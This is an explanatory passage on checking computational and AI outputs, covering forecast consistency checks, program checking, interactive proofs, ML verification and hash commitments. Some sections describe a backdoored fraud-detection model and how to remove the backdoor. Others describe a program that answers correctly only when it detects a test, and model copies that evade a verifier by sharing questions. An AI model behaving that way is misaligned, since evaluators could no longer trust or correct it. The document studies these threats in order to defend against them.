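| Check | What consistency requires | o1-mini failures (websites / news) | Correlation with Brier score (websites / news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% / 52% | 0.60 / −0.36 |
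| Paraphrase | Same forecast for a reworded question | 56% / 53% | 0.57 / 0.13 |
| And–or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% / 57% | 0.20 / 0.02 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% / 66% | 0.92 / 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same rule for three events | 30% / 54% | 0.78 / 0.75 |

Across all ten checks, the correlation was 0.62 for the website questions and 0.49 for the news questions. Paleka and colleagues note that they tested few forecasters, and that better models may be more consistent and more accurate. The failure rates are also two years old, so they are weak evidence about current models.

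A forecaster who knows nothing and answers 50 per cent to every question passes seven of the ten checks, including negation and paraphrase. The forecaster fails both conditional checks, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5, and one other. By the profit measure, the three failed checks had the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions. But a forecaster could pass all ten by calculating every answer as if each basic event were an independent coin toss. The checks are complete, since true probabilities always pass, but they have no soundness against a forecaster who knows only the rules of probability.

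Paleka and colleagues came close to building such a forecaster. Their program asked GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusted the answers to remove the trader's profit. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks the program had used, but they were not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate. A developer who trained a model to pass consistency checks might get the same result, and passing the checks would then no longer be a sign of accuracy. The researchers suggest having an adversary choose new checks that it expects the model to fail. They also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028. Once those questions resolve, evaluators will be able to compare consistency with accuracy over a longer period.

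All these checks compare answers to different questions. Contradictions are harder to establish when a forecaster changes its answer to the same question over time. In *The diachronic Bayesian*, Vovk (2024) proves that the usual requirement of coherence places no restriction on such changes, because the forecaster may have learned something that is not in the record. For example, a model whose forecast rises from 20 per cent on Monday to 90 per cent on Tuesday may have received news in between. Vovk instead tests the changes by letting a sceptic buy tickets at one day's forecast prices and sell them at the next day's. If the forecasts regularly rebound after a fall, the sceptic can profit from the pattern before anyone knows the outcome.

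## Checking a program by random questions

Consistency checks can expose a contradiction in a set of forecasts, but a forecaster who knows only the rules of probability can pass them all. In some mathematical problems, the answers for different inputs are much more strongly linked, so an evaluator who cannot solve the problem can still check a program's answer by running the program on related inputs.

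Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced this method, program checking, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is correct. A checker for a task T is a polynomial-time algorithm that may toss coins and put questions to the program P. According to Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, it must satisfy two conditions for every input x:

- If P is correct on all inputs, the checker accepts P(x) with probability at least 2/3.
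- If P(x) is wrong, the checker accepts it with probability below 1/3.

The evaluator can make both kinds of error as rare as needed by repeating the check and taking the majority verdict. A pass is evidence only that P's answer on x is correct. If P is right on x but wrong on other inputs, the definition allows either verdict.

The evaluator could instead write a second program and compare the two. But Warmbrand (2003) warns in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* that programmers are likely to make the same mistake twice. This approach also requires someone who can solve the problem.

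### Checking whether two graphs match

A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. Computer scientists know of no polynomial-time algorithm that decides this for every pair of graphs, but the problem has a checker.

If a program answers that two graphs of 20 points, G₁ and G₂, are isomorphic, the checker uses the program to find a renumbering of the points that turns G₁ into G₂. It attaches a marker, such as a large cluster of extra points, to point 1 of G₁. It then attaches the same marker to each point of G₂ in turn until the program answers that the marked graphs are isomorphic, which pairs point 1 with a point of G₂. The checker leaves these markers in place and repeats the process with a different marker for each remaining point, asking at most 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 questions in total. Finally,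 it compares the two graphs line by line under the renumbering, a test that non-isomorphic graphs cannot pass.

If the program answers that the graphs are not isomorphic, the checker tosses a coin to pick one of them, shuffles the numbering of its points, and asks whether the result is isomorphic to G₁. A correct program answers yes exactly when the checker picked G₁. But if the graphs are isomorphic, the shuffled graph gives no information about which one the checker picked, so the program's reply matches the coin toss only half the time, however much computing power it has. After 20 rounds, the probability that the checker fails to catch a wrong answer is below one in a million.

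### The linearity test

A checker judges one answer at a time. Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to estimate the proportion of all inputs on which a program is wrong.

Suppose a program is meant to multiply any number from 0 to 99 by 37 and keep the last two digits. The correct function f is linear, which means that f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y, if sums also keep only their last two digits. The test picks x and y at random, runs the program on x, y and x + y, and rejects the program if the outputs don't satisfy this equation. For x = 20 and y = 45, the correct outputs are 40, 65 and 5, which pass the test because 40 + 65 = 105, and the last two digits of 105 are 05.

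Let ε be the fraction of inputs on which the program differs from the nearest linear function, and δ the probability that one round of the test rejects. Each of the three questions, taken alone, is a uniformly random number, so the program gets it wrong with probability ε. A round can reject only if at least one answer is wrong, so δ is at most 3ε. A round always rejects if exactly one answer is wrong, although two wrong answers may cancel out. Any two of the questions are independent, so the program gets both wrong with probability ε². Allowing for the three possible pairs gives

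3ε − 6ε² ≤ δ ≤ 3ε.

If the program is wrong on 10 of the 100 inputs, each round has a 24 to 30 per cent chance of rejecting it. The chance that it passes 20 rounds in a row is therefore at most 0.76²⁰, or about 0.4 per cent. The original analysis by Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld gave δ ≥ 2ε/9, which guarantees a rejection rate of only 2.2 per cent per round for the same program.

The lower bound 3ε − 6ε² on the rejection rate δ cannot by itself rule out a very bad program when δ is low, because the bound falls back to zero when ε reaches one half. Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues cite a proof in *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two* that δ is at least 2/9 whenever ε is 1/4 or more. An evaluator who knows that the rejection rate is 3 per cent can therefore conclude that the program is wrong on between 1 and 1.03 per cent of inputs.

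The figure of 2/9 cannot be improved in general. Coppersmith's example program rounds each number to the nearest multiple of three, using arithmetic that wraps around at a multiple of three such as 99. It differs from every linear function on at least two thirds of inputs, yet the test rejects it only 2/9 of the time. For functions that turn a string of bits into a single bit, Bellare and colleagues proved that the rejection rate δ is always at least ε, the fraction of inputs on which the program differs from the nearest linear function.

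A program that multiplies by 38 instead of 37 passes every round, since it is also linear. Warmbrand describes a second test that catches it. The evaluator asks for f(z) and f(z + 1) at a random z and checks that they differ by 37.

### Correcting the answers

Once the evaluator knows that a program is mostly right, it can use the program to get the right answer on any input. To find f(x), it draws a random r and calculates f(x + r) − f(r) from the program's answers.

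Suppose the program is wrong on ten of its 100 inputs, including 20, where it returns 99 instead of 40. If r is 58, the evaluator asks about 78 (20 + 58) and 58. The program returns 86 and 46, and subtracting gives the correct answer, 40. Each question is uniformly random, so the program has a 10 per cent chance of getting each one wrong, and the evaluator's result has at most a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. Taking the most common result from 25 independent draws of r reduces this to about one in 2,700.

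Warmbrand gives a version for programs that multiply two numbers. The evaluator splits both numbers at random, so that x = x₁ + x₂ and y = y₁ + y₂, and adds the program's answers for the four products x₁y₁, x₁y₂, x₂y₁ and x₂y₂. For ordinary integers, the evaluator also corrects for wrapping around in the split. If the program is wrong on at most one sixteenth of inputs, all four answers are right at least three quarters of the time.

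These methods also work on a program designed to answer correctly only when it detects a test. Whatever x the evaluator cares about, x + r and r are each equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, as is each question in the linearity test. The program therefore cannot determine from a single question whether it is being tested or used, or which answer the evaluator wants. It can only be wrong on some fraction of random questions, which the linearity test measures.

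This protection disappears if the program can compare questions. A program that remembers the first question could subtract 58 from 78, find that the evaluator wants f(20), and choose its second answer so that its two answers differ by 99. The evaluator has to erase the program's memory between questions, or put the questions to separate copies that cannot communicate. The graph checker does not need this precaution, because earlier rounds reveal nothing about the next coin toss.

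### Which problems have this structure

Feigenbaum and Fortnow, in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, define in general terms the property that makes self-correction possible. A function f is random-self-reducible if a polynomial-time algorithm can calculate f(x) from the values of f at several random inputs. The distribution of each of these inputs, taken alone, must depend only on the length of x. The algorithm must succeed for at least three quarters of its random choices. In the "nonadaptive" version, it chooses all the inputs before seeing the value of f at any of them.

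Polynomials of low degree have this property because a few points determine the whole curve. Suppose a program computes the remainder of x² after division by 101. To find the value at 20, the evaluator picks a random step, say 7, and asks the program for the values at 27, 34 and 41. The answers are 22, 45 and 65. For any polynomial of degree two, the value one step before three evenly spaced points is three times the first answer, minus three times the second, plus the third. This gives 66 − 135 + 65 = −4, which is equivalent to 97, the remainder when 20² = 400 is divided by 101.

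A polynomial of degree d needs d + 1 questions, so the error can grow to d + 1 times the program's own error rate. One example is the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant except that every minus sign becomes a plus, but which is extremely hard to compute, unlike the determinant. For a 20 × 20 matrix it has degree 20, and a program wrong on 1 per cent of random matrices gives a corrected answer that is wrong at most 21 per cent of the time. Repetition then reduces the error as before. Other functions with suitable structure include matrix multiplication and raising numbers to powers in remainder arithmetic.

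Satisfiability and the other hardest problems in NP probably lack this structure. Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that if any of them had a nonadaptive random self-reduction, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly large complexity classes built on NP, would stop growing at its third level, which most researchers think does not happen. The theorem leaves open whether these problems have checkers, but Feigenbaum and Fortnow conclude that any checkers would need radically different techniques. *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) shows that a broader notion of checking would cover these problems if a special type of cryptographic proof exists.

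A problem can have a checker even when this kind of self-correction is unavailable. Arora and Barak explain that a problem has a checker whenever it has an interactive proof whose prover only needs to solve that same problem. The switch-setting game from PSPACE is one such problem.

Open-ended tasks mostly lack both kinds of structure. No known formula combines the answers to several random requests into a good legal contract for a particular client. An evaluator can reword the request, but every version describes the same client and deal, so a system can recognise the client in all of them and treat that client badly each time. The consistency checks on forecasts have this weakness too, since a question about an event and a question about its opposite both name the event.

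### Verifying a model with less data than training needs

Machine learning usually has no exact equation to test, but an evaluator can compare a model's predictions with real data. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) describes a seller who offers a model with 80 per cent accuracy for $1,000,000. About 18,400 fresh examples are enough to measure its accuracy to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, however large the model is. But the buyer still would not know whether 80 per cent is good. The data may be so noisy that no model could do better, or a similar model might reach 95 per cent.

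Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, therefore compare the model h with the best one in some class H. If L(h) is the fraction of inputs that h labels wrongly, the buyer should accept only if

L(h) ≤ min L(h′) + ε, where the minimum is over all models h′ in H.

An honest seller must be able to convince the buyer with high probability, using a realistic amount of data and computation. A dishonest seller must fail with high probability, even with unlimited computing power. Cryptographic proof that the seller ran the promised training program would not be enough, because the training data may have been poor.

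If the buyer knows that some model in H makes no errors, the minimum error is zero and the buyer only needs to measure the accuracy of h. Otherwise the seller has to prove that no model in H is much better than h. The amount of data this takes depends on the VC dimension d of H, the largest number of inputs that models in H can label in every possible combination.

For some classes, the seller can send a summary that divides the data into about d/ε cells and gives the probability of each. The buyer checks the summary against fresh samples, then uses it to calculate the lowest possible error. The check can require few samples because, if the summary is false, two samples fall in the same cell more or less often than the buyer would expect. Suppose the summary spreads the data evenly over a million cells, but the real data fall evenly into only half of them. Among 5,000 samples, the buyer would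 expect about 12 pairs in the same cell if the summary were true, but would find about 25. The seller cannot prepare for this test without knowing which samples the buyer will draw.

This method takes about √d/ε^2.5 samples. When d is one million, that is roughly a thousand times fewer than learning the model from scratch, ignoring factors that depend on ε. Mutreja and Shafer (2022) proved in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* that verification needs at least about √d/ε² samples for every class if the data may follow any distribution. However, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues found a class for which verification takes almost as many samples as learning.

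The buyer can also use data that is easier to collect. For one broad class of functions, the seller must get labels for inputs it chooses, which may require special experiments, while the buyer needs only random examples. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) extends this approach with general tools and protocols for more classes. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows that verifying a class of models is closely related to checking whether data match a known distribution when only tests from a fixed, limited class count, as in outcome indistinguishability.

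### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A model that passes this kind of verification can still misbehave on rare inputs, because the guarantee covers only its average error. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, give the example of a tax authority that buys a fraud detector with 90 per cent accuracy. The seller has built in a backdoor that makes the model approve any fraudulent return if its address is changed in a small, secret way. Cryptography can make such a backdoor undetectable, but self-correction can sometimes remove it without detecting it.

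The repaired model must behave almost exactly like one drawn from a "clean" distribution, which the buyer defines without reference to the seller's model. This requires the seller's model to be accurate on average, which the buyer can test, and the true labels to be close to a known type of function. The buyer usually has to assume the second condition, but need not trust the seller for it, because the seller does not control those labels.

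When the true label is close to a linear function of n measurements, the buyer can estimate the label at x by drawing two points on a straight line with x, each uniformly random on its own over the permitted inputs, and extending the line through the model's two answers back to x. If the points are at distances 0.8 and 0.9 from x and the answers are 18 and 19, the estimate at x is 10. The buyer repeats this and takes the median. The formula f(x + r) − f(r) no longer works because real measurements have limits, and x + r may fall outside them. Even inside the limits, x + r is not uniformly random, so the seller may be able to corrupt the places where it is likely to fall. The two-point method needs no labelled data beyond what the buyer used to test the model's accuracy. The number of questions does not grow with n, whereas the number of examples needed to fit a linear function from scratch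 grows at least in proportion to n.

Extending the line also magnifies small errors. If the first answer were 18.1 instead of 18, the result would be 10.9. With more measurements, the two random points tend to lie closer together relative to their distance from x, and the magnification grows in proportion to the number of measurements, n. By the theorem, the answer is within δ of the clean one if the seller's model is within δ/20n of a linear function on almost all inputs. With 100 measurements, the model's error must be 2,000 times smaller than the error allowed in the buyer's answer. The seller can still control where the answer falls within the margin δ. A second method prevents the seller from pushing the average answer up or down if the noise in the true labels is harmless.

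Another method repairs the whole model at once. It applies when the true labels are close to a weighted sum of a few patterns, each of which depends on whether a certain group of input bits contains an odd number of 1s. If every pattern's weight is large enough, any sufficiently accurate model must contain them all, whatever else the seller has hidden in it. An efficient algorithm finds the patterns by querying the model, and the buyer re-estimates their weights from fresh data. Shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs meet these conditions.

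A more familiar defence, randomised smoothing, runs the model on many inputs close to x and combines the outputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues explain that it fails against a deliberate backdoor because the seller can corrupt every input near x without noticeably lowering average accuracy. Their own methods avoid this because each question is random over the whole range of inputs. They also show that no method of repair can be secure for every distribution of data, so the tax authority would first need good reason to believe that real fraud follows one of these simple patterns.

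## Interactive proofs with a weak verifier

A program checker tests a program by asking it to solve other instances of the same problem. In an interactive proof, the verifier can ask the prover any question, which lets it check claims far harder than any it could settle alone. The verifier runs in polynomial time and may toss coins. It must meet much the same standard as a program checker, accepting a true claim from an honest prover with probability at least 2/3 and a false claim from any prover, however powerful, with probability at most 1/3. IP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer can be proved this way.

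### What randomness and interaction add

A verifier that asks questions but never tosses a coin can verify no more than a reader of written proofs can, because the prover can predict every question and write out the whole conversation in advance. Tossing coins without asking questions may let a verifier check slightly more. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992), in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, describe the proofs checked this way as "publishable proofs", since a reader could run the randomized check years later without the prover's help. László Babai had shown that such proofs work only for problems within the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

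A verifier that can flip coins and question the prover can ask questions the prover cannot predict. For example, it can secretly pick one of two graphs at random, shuffle its vertex labels, and ask the prover which graph it picked. Repeated correct answers are strong evidence that the graphs are not isomorphic, although nobody knows of a short written proof for every such pair. Even so, Lund and colleagues recall, theorists generally believed that IP was not much larger than NP. They did not expect an interactive proof that a Boolean formula has no satisfying assignment. The sum-check protocol of Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan provides one.

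### The sum-check protocol

The prover claims to know the sum of a polynomial over all inputs of zeros and ones. Take

g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁x₂ + 2x₂x₃ + x₁,

with all arithmetic modulo 101, so that only the remainder after division by 101 counts. The sum over the eight inputs is 10.

In the first round, the prover replaces x₁ with X and adds up g over the four settings of x₂ and x₃, which gives 6X + 2. The verifier checks that the values at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to 10, then draws a random number from 0 to 100, here 7, and substitutes it for X to get 44. The prover must now show that the sum over x₂ and x₃ is 44 when x₁ is 7. Each round removes one variable in the same way.

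| Round | Prover's message | Verifier's check | Random challenge | Next claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6X + 2 | 2 + 8 = 10 | 7 | 44 |
| 2 | 16X + 14 | 14 + 30 = 44 | 5 | 94 |
| 3 | 10X + 42 | 42 + 52 = 94 | 3 | 72 |

The verifier finally calculates g(7, 5, 3) = 35 + 30 + 7 = 72 for itself and accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 11. The true message, 6X + 2, would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a different line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. One possible run, with the same challenges, is:

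| Round | Prover's message | Verifier's check | Random challenge | Next claim | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7X + 2 | 2 + 9 = 11 | 7 | 51 | 44 |
| 2 | 23X + 14 | 14 + 37 = 51 | 5 | 28 | 94 |
| 3 | 45X + 42 | 42 + 87 = 129, or 28 | 3 | 76 | 72 |

Every check passes until the last one, when the verifier finds that g(7, 5, 3) is 72 and rejects.

The prover escapes detection only if a challenge lands where its false line crosses the true one. For example, 37X + 88 also passes the first check, and at X = 7 it gives the true value, 44. A prover that sent this line and then drew the challenge 7 could answer honestly afterwards, and the verifier would accept the false sum. Two different lines cross at most once, so at most one of the 101 possible challenges in each round lets the prover escape. Over three rounds, the chance of escape is at most 3/101, or about 3 per cent. In general,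 the bound is md/p for m variables, degree at most d in each, and arithmetic modulo a prime p, because two different single-variable polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points.

The verifier needs challenges that the prover cannot predict, but it needs no secrets. The graph checker does have to hide which graph it shuffled, but the sum-check verifier can announce each challenge openly once the prover has sent its message. If it announced the challenge 7 before that, the prover could choose 37X + 88 and be certain to escape detection.

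When the sum has only eight terms, the verifier would do better to add them up itself. With 40 variables, the sum has over a trillion terms, but the verifier still only needs to make 40 short checks and calculate one value of g.

### From sums to PSPACE

To use sum-check on the switch-setting problem, the verifier turns each rule into a polynomial. The rule "switch 1 on, or switch 2 off, or switch 3 on" becomes

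1 − (1 − x₁)x₂(1 − x₃),

which is 0 if a setting breaks the rule and 1 if it obeys. The product of these polynomials is 1 exactly when a setting obeys every rule, so its sum over all settings counts the working ones. The claim that no setting works becomes the claim that this sum is zero. For 300 switches and 1,000 rules, the verifier can use a prime above 2³⁰⁰, which is larger than any possible count. A lying prover then escapes with probability at most 300 × 1,000/2³⁰⁰, or less than one in 10⁸⁴.

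Lund and colleagues worked with the permanent of a matrix. To check a 20 × 20 permanent, the verifier asks the prover for the twenty 19 × 19 permanents that determine it, then merges these claims two at a time until one remains. To merge claims about matrices C and D, it asks for the permanent of C + x(D − C) as a polynomial in x. It checks that the values at x = 0 and x = 1 match the two claims, draws a random a, and keeps only the claim about C + a(D − C). If either original claim was false, the new one almost certainly is too. The proof takes 209 steps, while the permanent is a sum of 20! terms, or about 2.4 billion billion. The chance of error is below one in 100 trillion.

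Adi Shamir extended the method to the game in which two players take turns setting the switches, and therefore to every problem in PSPACE. The opponent's turns become products instead of sums, which would double the polynomial's degree each time, so Shamir added extra variables to keep the degree low. A computer with polynomial memory can also work out the best replies to any verifier by exploring the possible conversations one branch at a time, so no problem outside PSPACE has an interactive proof. Together, these results show that IP = PSPACE.

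Soundness holds however much computing power the prover has, because it depends on how many points two different polynomials share, which computation can't change. However, the challenges must be truly random. If the verifier took them from a pseudorandom generator, a prover with unlimited computing power could search for the seed that produces the first few challenges and predict the rest.

### The honest prover's workload

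The honest prover may need more computing power than any real system has. In the example with 300 switches, its first message is a sum over 2²⁹⁹ settings, or about 10⁹⁰. A clever search program might discover, without examining every setting, that none works, but it couldn't carry out this proof, so the verifier would have to reject it even though its answer was right.

Making the problem easier does not necessarily make the prover's work feasible. According to MIT's *SumCheck* lecture notes (2026), Shamir's prover needs at least 2^(M log M) steps for a computation that uses M bits of memory. For 100 bits, that is about 10²⁰⁰ steps, although the computation itself can pass through at most 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, different states before it repeats.

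Cryptographers often avoid the difficulty by giving the honest prover a secret, such as the factors of a number it generated itself. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) point out in *Delegating Computation* that this does not work when the question comes from outside, as when a client sends a job to a server. They looked for proofs in which an honest server does only a reasonable amount of extra work and the client does far less than the job itself would take.

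### Doubly efficient proofs

A proof is doubly efficient if the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in almost linear time, meaning not much longer than it takes to read the input. Soundness still holds against provers with unlimited computing power. A verifier with polynomial time could solve any problem that has such a proof without the prover's help, so the benefit is the time saved.

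Goldreich (2018) gives a simple example in *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*. Suppose a network has 1,024 points and the prover claims that no four of them are all joined to one another. Naming four such points would disprove the claim, but to prove it, the prover applies sum-check to a polynomial that counts such groups. Each point has a ten-digit binary number, so four points make 40 variables, and the polynomial has degree 3 in each. With arithmetic modulo a prime above 2⁴⁰, the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim is below one in nine billion. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the prover takes about 1,024⁴ steps, one for each ordered choice of four points, and the verifier takes about 1,024². At a billion steps a second, that is about 18 minutes for the prover and a millisecond for the verifier.

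Goldwasser and colleagues handle a much wider range of computations by writing each one as a circuit made of layers of simple gates. Each gate combines two values from the layer below. The prover begins with a claim about the output. Sum-check reduces this to a claim about the layer below, and the process repeats until it reaches the input, which the verifier can read directly. A claim about one layer usually leads to two claims about the next, and the verifier merges them into one at a random point, as in the proof for the permanent.

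A circuit with 30 layers of 2²⁵ gates has about a billion gates. Each gate takes its inputs from two gates in the layer below, and each of those is identified by a 25-bit number, so checking a layer takes about 50 rounds, one per bit. The whole check takes about 1,500 rounds, with a few numbers exchanged in each, and the verifier never evaluates the gates itself. It does need to know how they are connected, which it can calculate from a short description if the wiring is regular enough. If the wiring is irregular, the verifier can study it beforehand and keep a short summary, but it can use each summary only once because reuse would destroy soundness.

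This method saves the verifier little work if the computation needs many sequential steps, since each step adds a layer. *Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation* (Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, 2016) covers long computations that use little memory. The table gives running times for inputs of length n, omitting logarithmic factors for the verifiers. Goldreich states the result in the last row for memory below √n.

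| Proof | Computations covered | Honest prover's time | Verifier's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir | Memory M | At least 2^(M log M) | Polynomial |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Regular circuits with S gates and d layers, d close to n or less | Polynomial in S | n + d |
| Reingold and colleagues | Polynomial time, memory M | Polynomial in n | n + M²n^δ, for any chosen δ > 0 |

In the last row, the number of rounds stays the same as the input grows but rises exponentially as δ gets smaller. A polynomial-time prover can still need a lot of computation, and much of the later work has gone into reducing it. Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler built the first working system based on the circuit method.

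Neither method covers every polynomial-time computation, and no method with this kind of soundness could cover a computation that needs much more memory than its input. Goldreich explains that if a problem has a doubly efficient proof, anyone could solve it by going through all possible conversations with the verifier. Each conversation is short, so this takes little more memory than the input, although it may take a very long time.

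### Separate provers and fixed proofs

A verifier can check still harder claims if it has two provers that cannot communicate. Suppose they claim that the points of a network with 1,000 lines can be coloured red, green or blue so that every line joins points of different colours. A single prover, asked for the colours at the ends of a random line, can always name two different ones even if no such colouring exists. So the verifier asks one prover for both colours and the other for the colour of one end, chosen at random, and rejects if the answers disagree.

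The second prover sees only one point in each round, so its answers amount to a fixed colouring. If the claim is false, that colouring gives both ends of some line the same colour. The verifier picks this line with probability at least 1/1,000. The first prover must name two different colours, so it contradicts the second at one end or the other, and the verifier asks about that end half the time. The verifier therefore catches the lie with probability at least 1/2,000 in each round, and after 10,000 rounds the chance of missing it is less than 1 per cent.

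Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that separate provers can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true claim in NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long. This result is written MIP = NEXP, where MIP is the class of problems with multi-prover proofs. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) gives the verifier's running time for a computation of T steps as a power of log T, plus slightly more than the time needed to read the input.

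The verifier has to keep the provers apart while it questions them. The provers can have unlimited computing power and agree on a strategy beforehand, so two copies of one AI model could serve as the provers. But the guarantee no longer holds if one copy learns what the verifier asked the other. In a debate, by contrast, each side can hear what the other says.

The verifier doesn't need the second prover if the colouring is already written down. It can pick a random line and read the colours at its ends. But if the colouring fails on one of 1,000 lines, this check catches the false claim only one time in 1,000. Arora, Safra and others removed this weakness in the 1990s by proving the PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proof"). It shows that anyone with an ordinary proof of a claim in NP can rewrite it, at polynomial length, so that the verifier needs to read only a fixed number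 of bits at random places. If the claim is false, each check rejects it with probability at least one half, whatever the text contains. Twenty checks reduce the chance of error to below one in a million, however long the proof is.

Checking a proof this way works only if the text cannot change once the verifier starts reading. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the verifier must either hold the whole proof or have some guarantee that the prover can't alter it, which is hard to arrange over a network. A server that supplies colours on request can, like the single prover, make up two different colours for the ends of whichever line the verifier checks. Succinct arguments use cryptography to hold the prover to a fixed text, but they provide only computational soundness, which holds against provers with limited computing power.

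### Models trained to prove their answers

A language model does not automatically know how to play the honest prover. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train models to answer a question and then convince a fixed verifier that the answer is right. People write the verifier by hand and prove that it is sound for every question and every prover. The model only has to do well on average. Its verifiability is

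Pr[V accepts the model's answer and proof],

for a question drawn at random from a given distribution. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, a model with verifiability β is correct at least β − s of the time.

Their experiment used the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. A proof consists of two further numbers. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6 and a valid proof is −1 and 3, because −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. The verifier checks that this sum is correct and that 6 divides both 84 and 30. No wrong answer can pass, because any sum of this form is a multiple of the greatest common divisor, and any larger multiple fails to divide at least one of the two original numbers.

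Amit and colleagues trained small transformers with 6.3 million parameters and tested them on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with the verifier's verdict as reward | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Accepted proofs with intermediate steps of the calculation | 98.6% | 96.0% |

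The reinforcement learning run started from a model that could prove fewer than half of its answers and took four million iterations, while training with intermediate steps took only 100,000. The models trained with intermediate steps also proved answers that needed more steps than their training examples showed, so they had learned to do more than copy out the calculation.

A valid proof shows that the model's answer is correct for that pair of numbers, but a rejected proof is only weak evidence that the answer is wrong. About 97 per cent of the answers that the 60.3 per cent model failed to prove were correct, as were about two thirds of those that the best model failed to prove. A user who discarded every unproved answer would therefore discard mostly correct ones.

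An ordinary computer can find greatest common divisors almost instantly with Euclid's algorithm, so the experiment does not involve a verifier that is weaker than the task. It shows that a model can learn to produce proofs along with its answers. Each new ability needs its own verifier and, so far, its own model. For harder tasks, a doubly efficient prover can supply the examples of accepted proofs. A trainer can also pick a solution first and build a problem around it, though the model may then learn patterns specific to how the problems were built.

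Amit and colleagues report that developers have since widely adopted a verifier's verdict as a reward. The guarantee carries over only if someone has proved the verifier sound. If the verifier accepts some wrong answers, training will reward the model for finding them.

### Questions with an exact definition

The theory assumes a verifier that makes every check without error. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) contrasts this with a person reviewing a model's answer, who may make mistakes. If a person carried out a 40-round proof by hand and made mistakes on 1 per cent of the checks, about a third of runs would contain at least one mistake, which could cause an honest prover to fail.

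Sum-check also needs exact arithmetic, but neural networks round their numbers at every step. In *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues adapt the protocol by letting each check be off by a small amount δ. If the prover's original claim is wrong by Δ, the chance that the verifier accepts it depends on the ratio δ/Δ. The verifier will probably catch a large error but may miss one close to the size of the rounding error.

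A more serious limit is that the question must be a precisely specified computation. At the end of the small example, the verifier calculates g(7, 5, 3), although the original sum involves only zeros and ones. It can do this because it has a formula for g that works for any numbers. The question "would a competent lawyer approve this clause?" has no such formula. Chen and colleagues identify this as the main reason the classical results do not carry over directly to AI safety, where a task may depend on an oracle such as human judgement. IP = PSPACE can then fail, since the verifier may have no way to extend the oracle's answers beyond the questions the oracle was built for.

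An evaluator can always replace a vague question with an exact one, but the answer may not settle the vague question. For instance, running a given model on a given prompt is an exact computation, and *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) mentions earlier work on "proofs of inference", which certify that an output came from a particular model. A client who received a contract with such a proof would know which model drafted it, but would still need a lawyer to check its terms.

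## Cryptographic verification and the assumptions it rests on

A prover that supplies pieces of a proof on request can make up each piece to suit the question. In 1992 Joe Kilian showed how a verifier can use a hash function to make a single prover commit to a fixed text. The messages can be far shorter than the text, but the method is sound only against provers that cannot break the hash function. Cryptographers call such a method an argument, and reserve "proof" for methods that are sound even against provers with unlimited computing power.

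### Committing to a long proof

Kilian's protocol needs a collision-resistant hash function, for which no efficient algorithm can find two inputs with the same output. Such pairs, called collisions, must exist because the function turns inputs of any length into a fixed-length output, such as 256 bits. At that length, the best general method of finding a collision takes about 2¹²⁸ hashes.

The prover uses the function to build a tree. For a text with eight entries, it hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs to get four new hashes, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. To reveal entry 3 later, it sends that entry with the hash of entry 4, the hash that covers entries 1 and 2, and the hash that covers entries 5 to 8. The verifier uses these to recalculate the root. If the prover could reveal two different values for entry 3, both calculations would end at the same root,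 so at some point two different inputs would have produced the same hash.

Suppose the prover claims that some setting of a billion switches obeys a list of rules. The setting itself takes up 125 megabytes. The PCP theorem lets the prover rewrite it so that the verifier needs to read only a few random bits. Suppose the rewritten text has 2⁴⁰ bits (137 gigabytes) and each check reads three of them. The protocol then runs as follows:

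1. The verifier picks a hash function at random from a large family, so that nobody can have prepared a collision in advance.
2. The prover builds the tree over the rewritten text and sends the root, which is 32 bytes long.
3. The verifier sends random numbers that select 60 positions, enough for twenty checks.
4. The prover reveals those 60 bits, each with the 40 hashes needed to recalculate the root.
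5. The verifier recalculates the root for every bit and carries out the twenty checks.

The prover sends about 77 kilobytes in all. If the claim is false and the prover can't find a collision, the verifier accepts with a probability of about one in a million.

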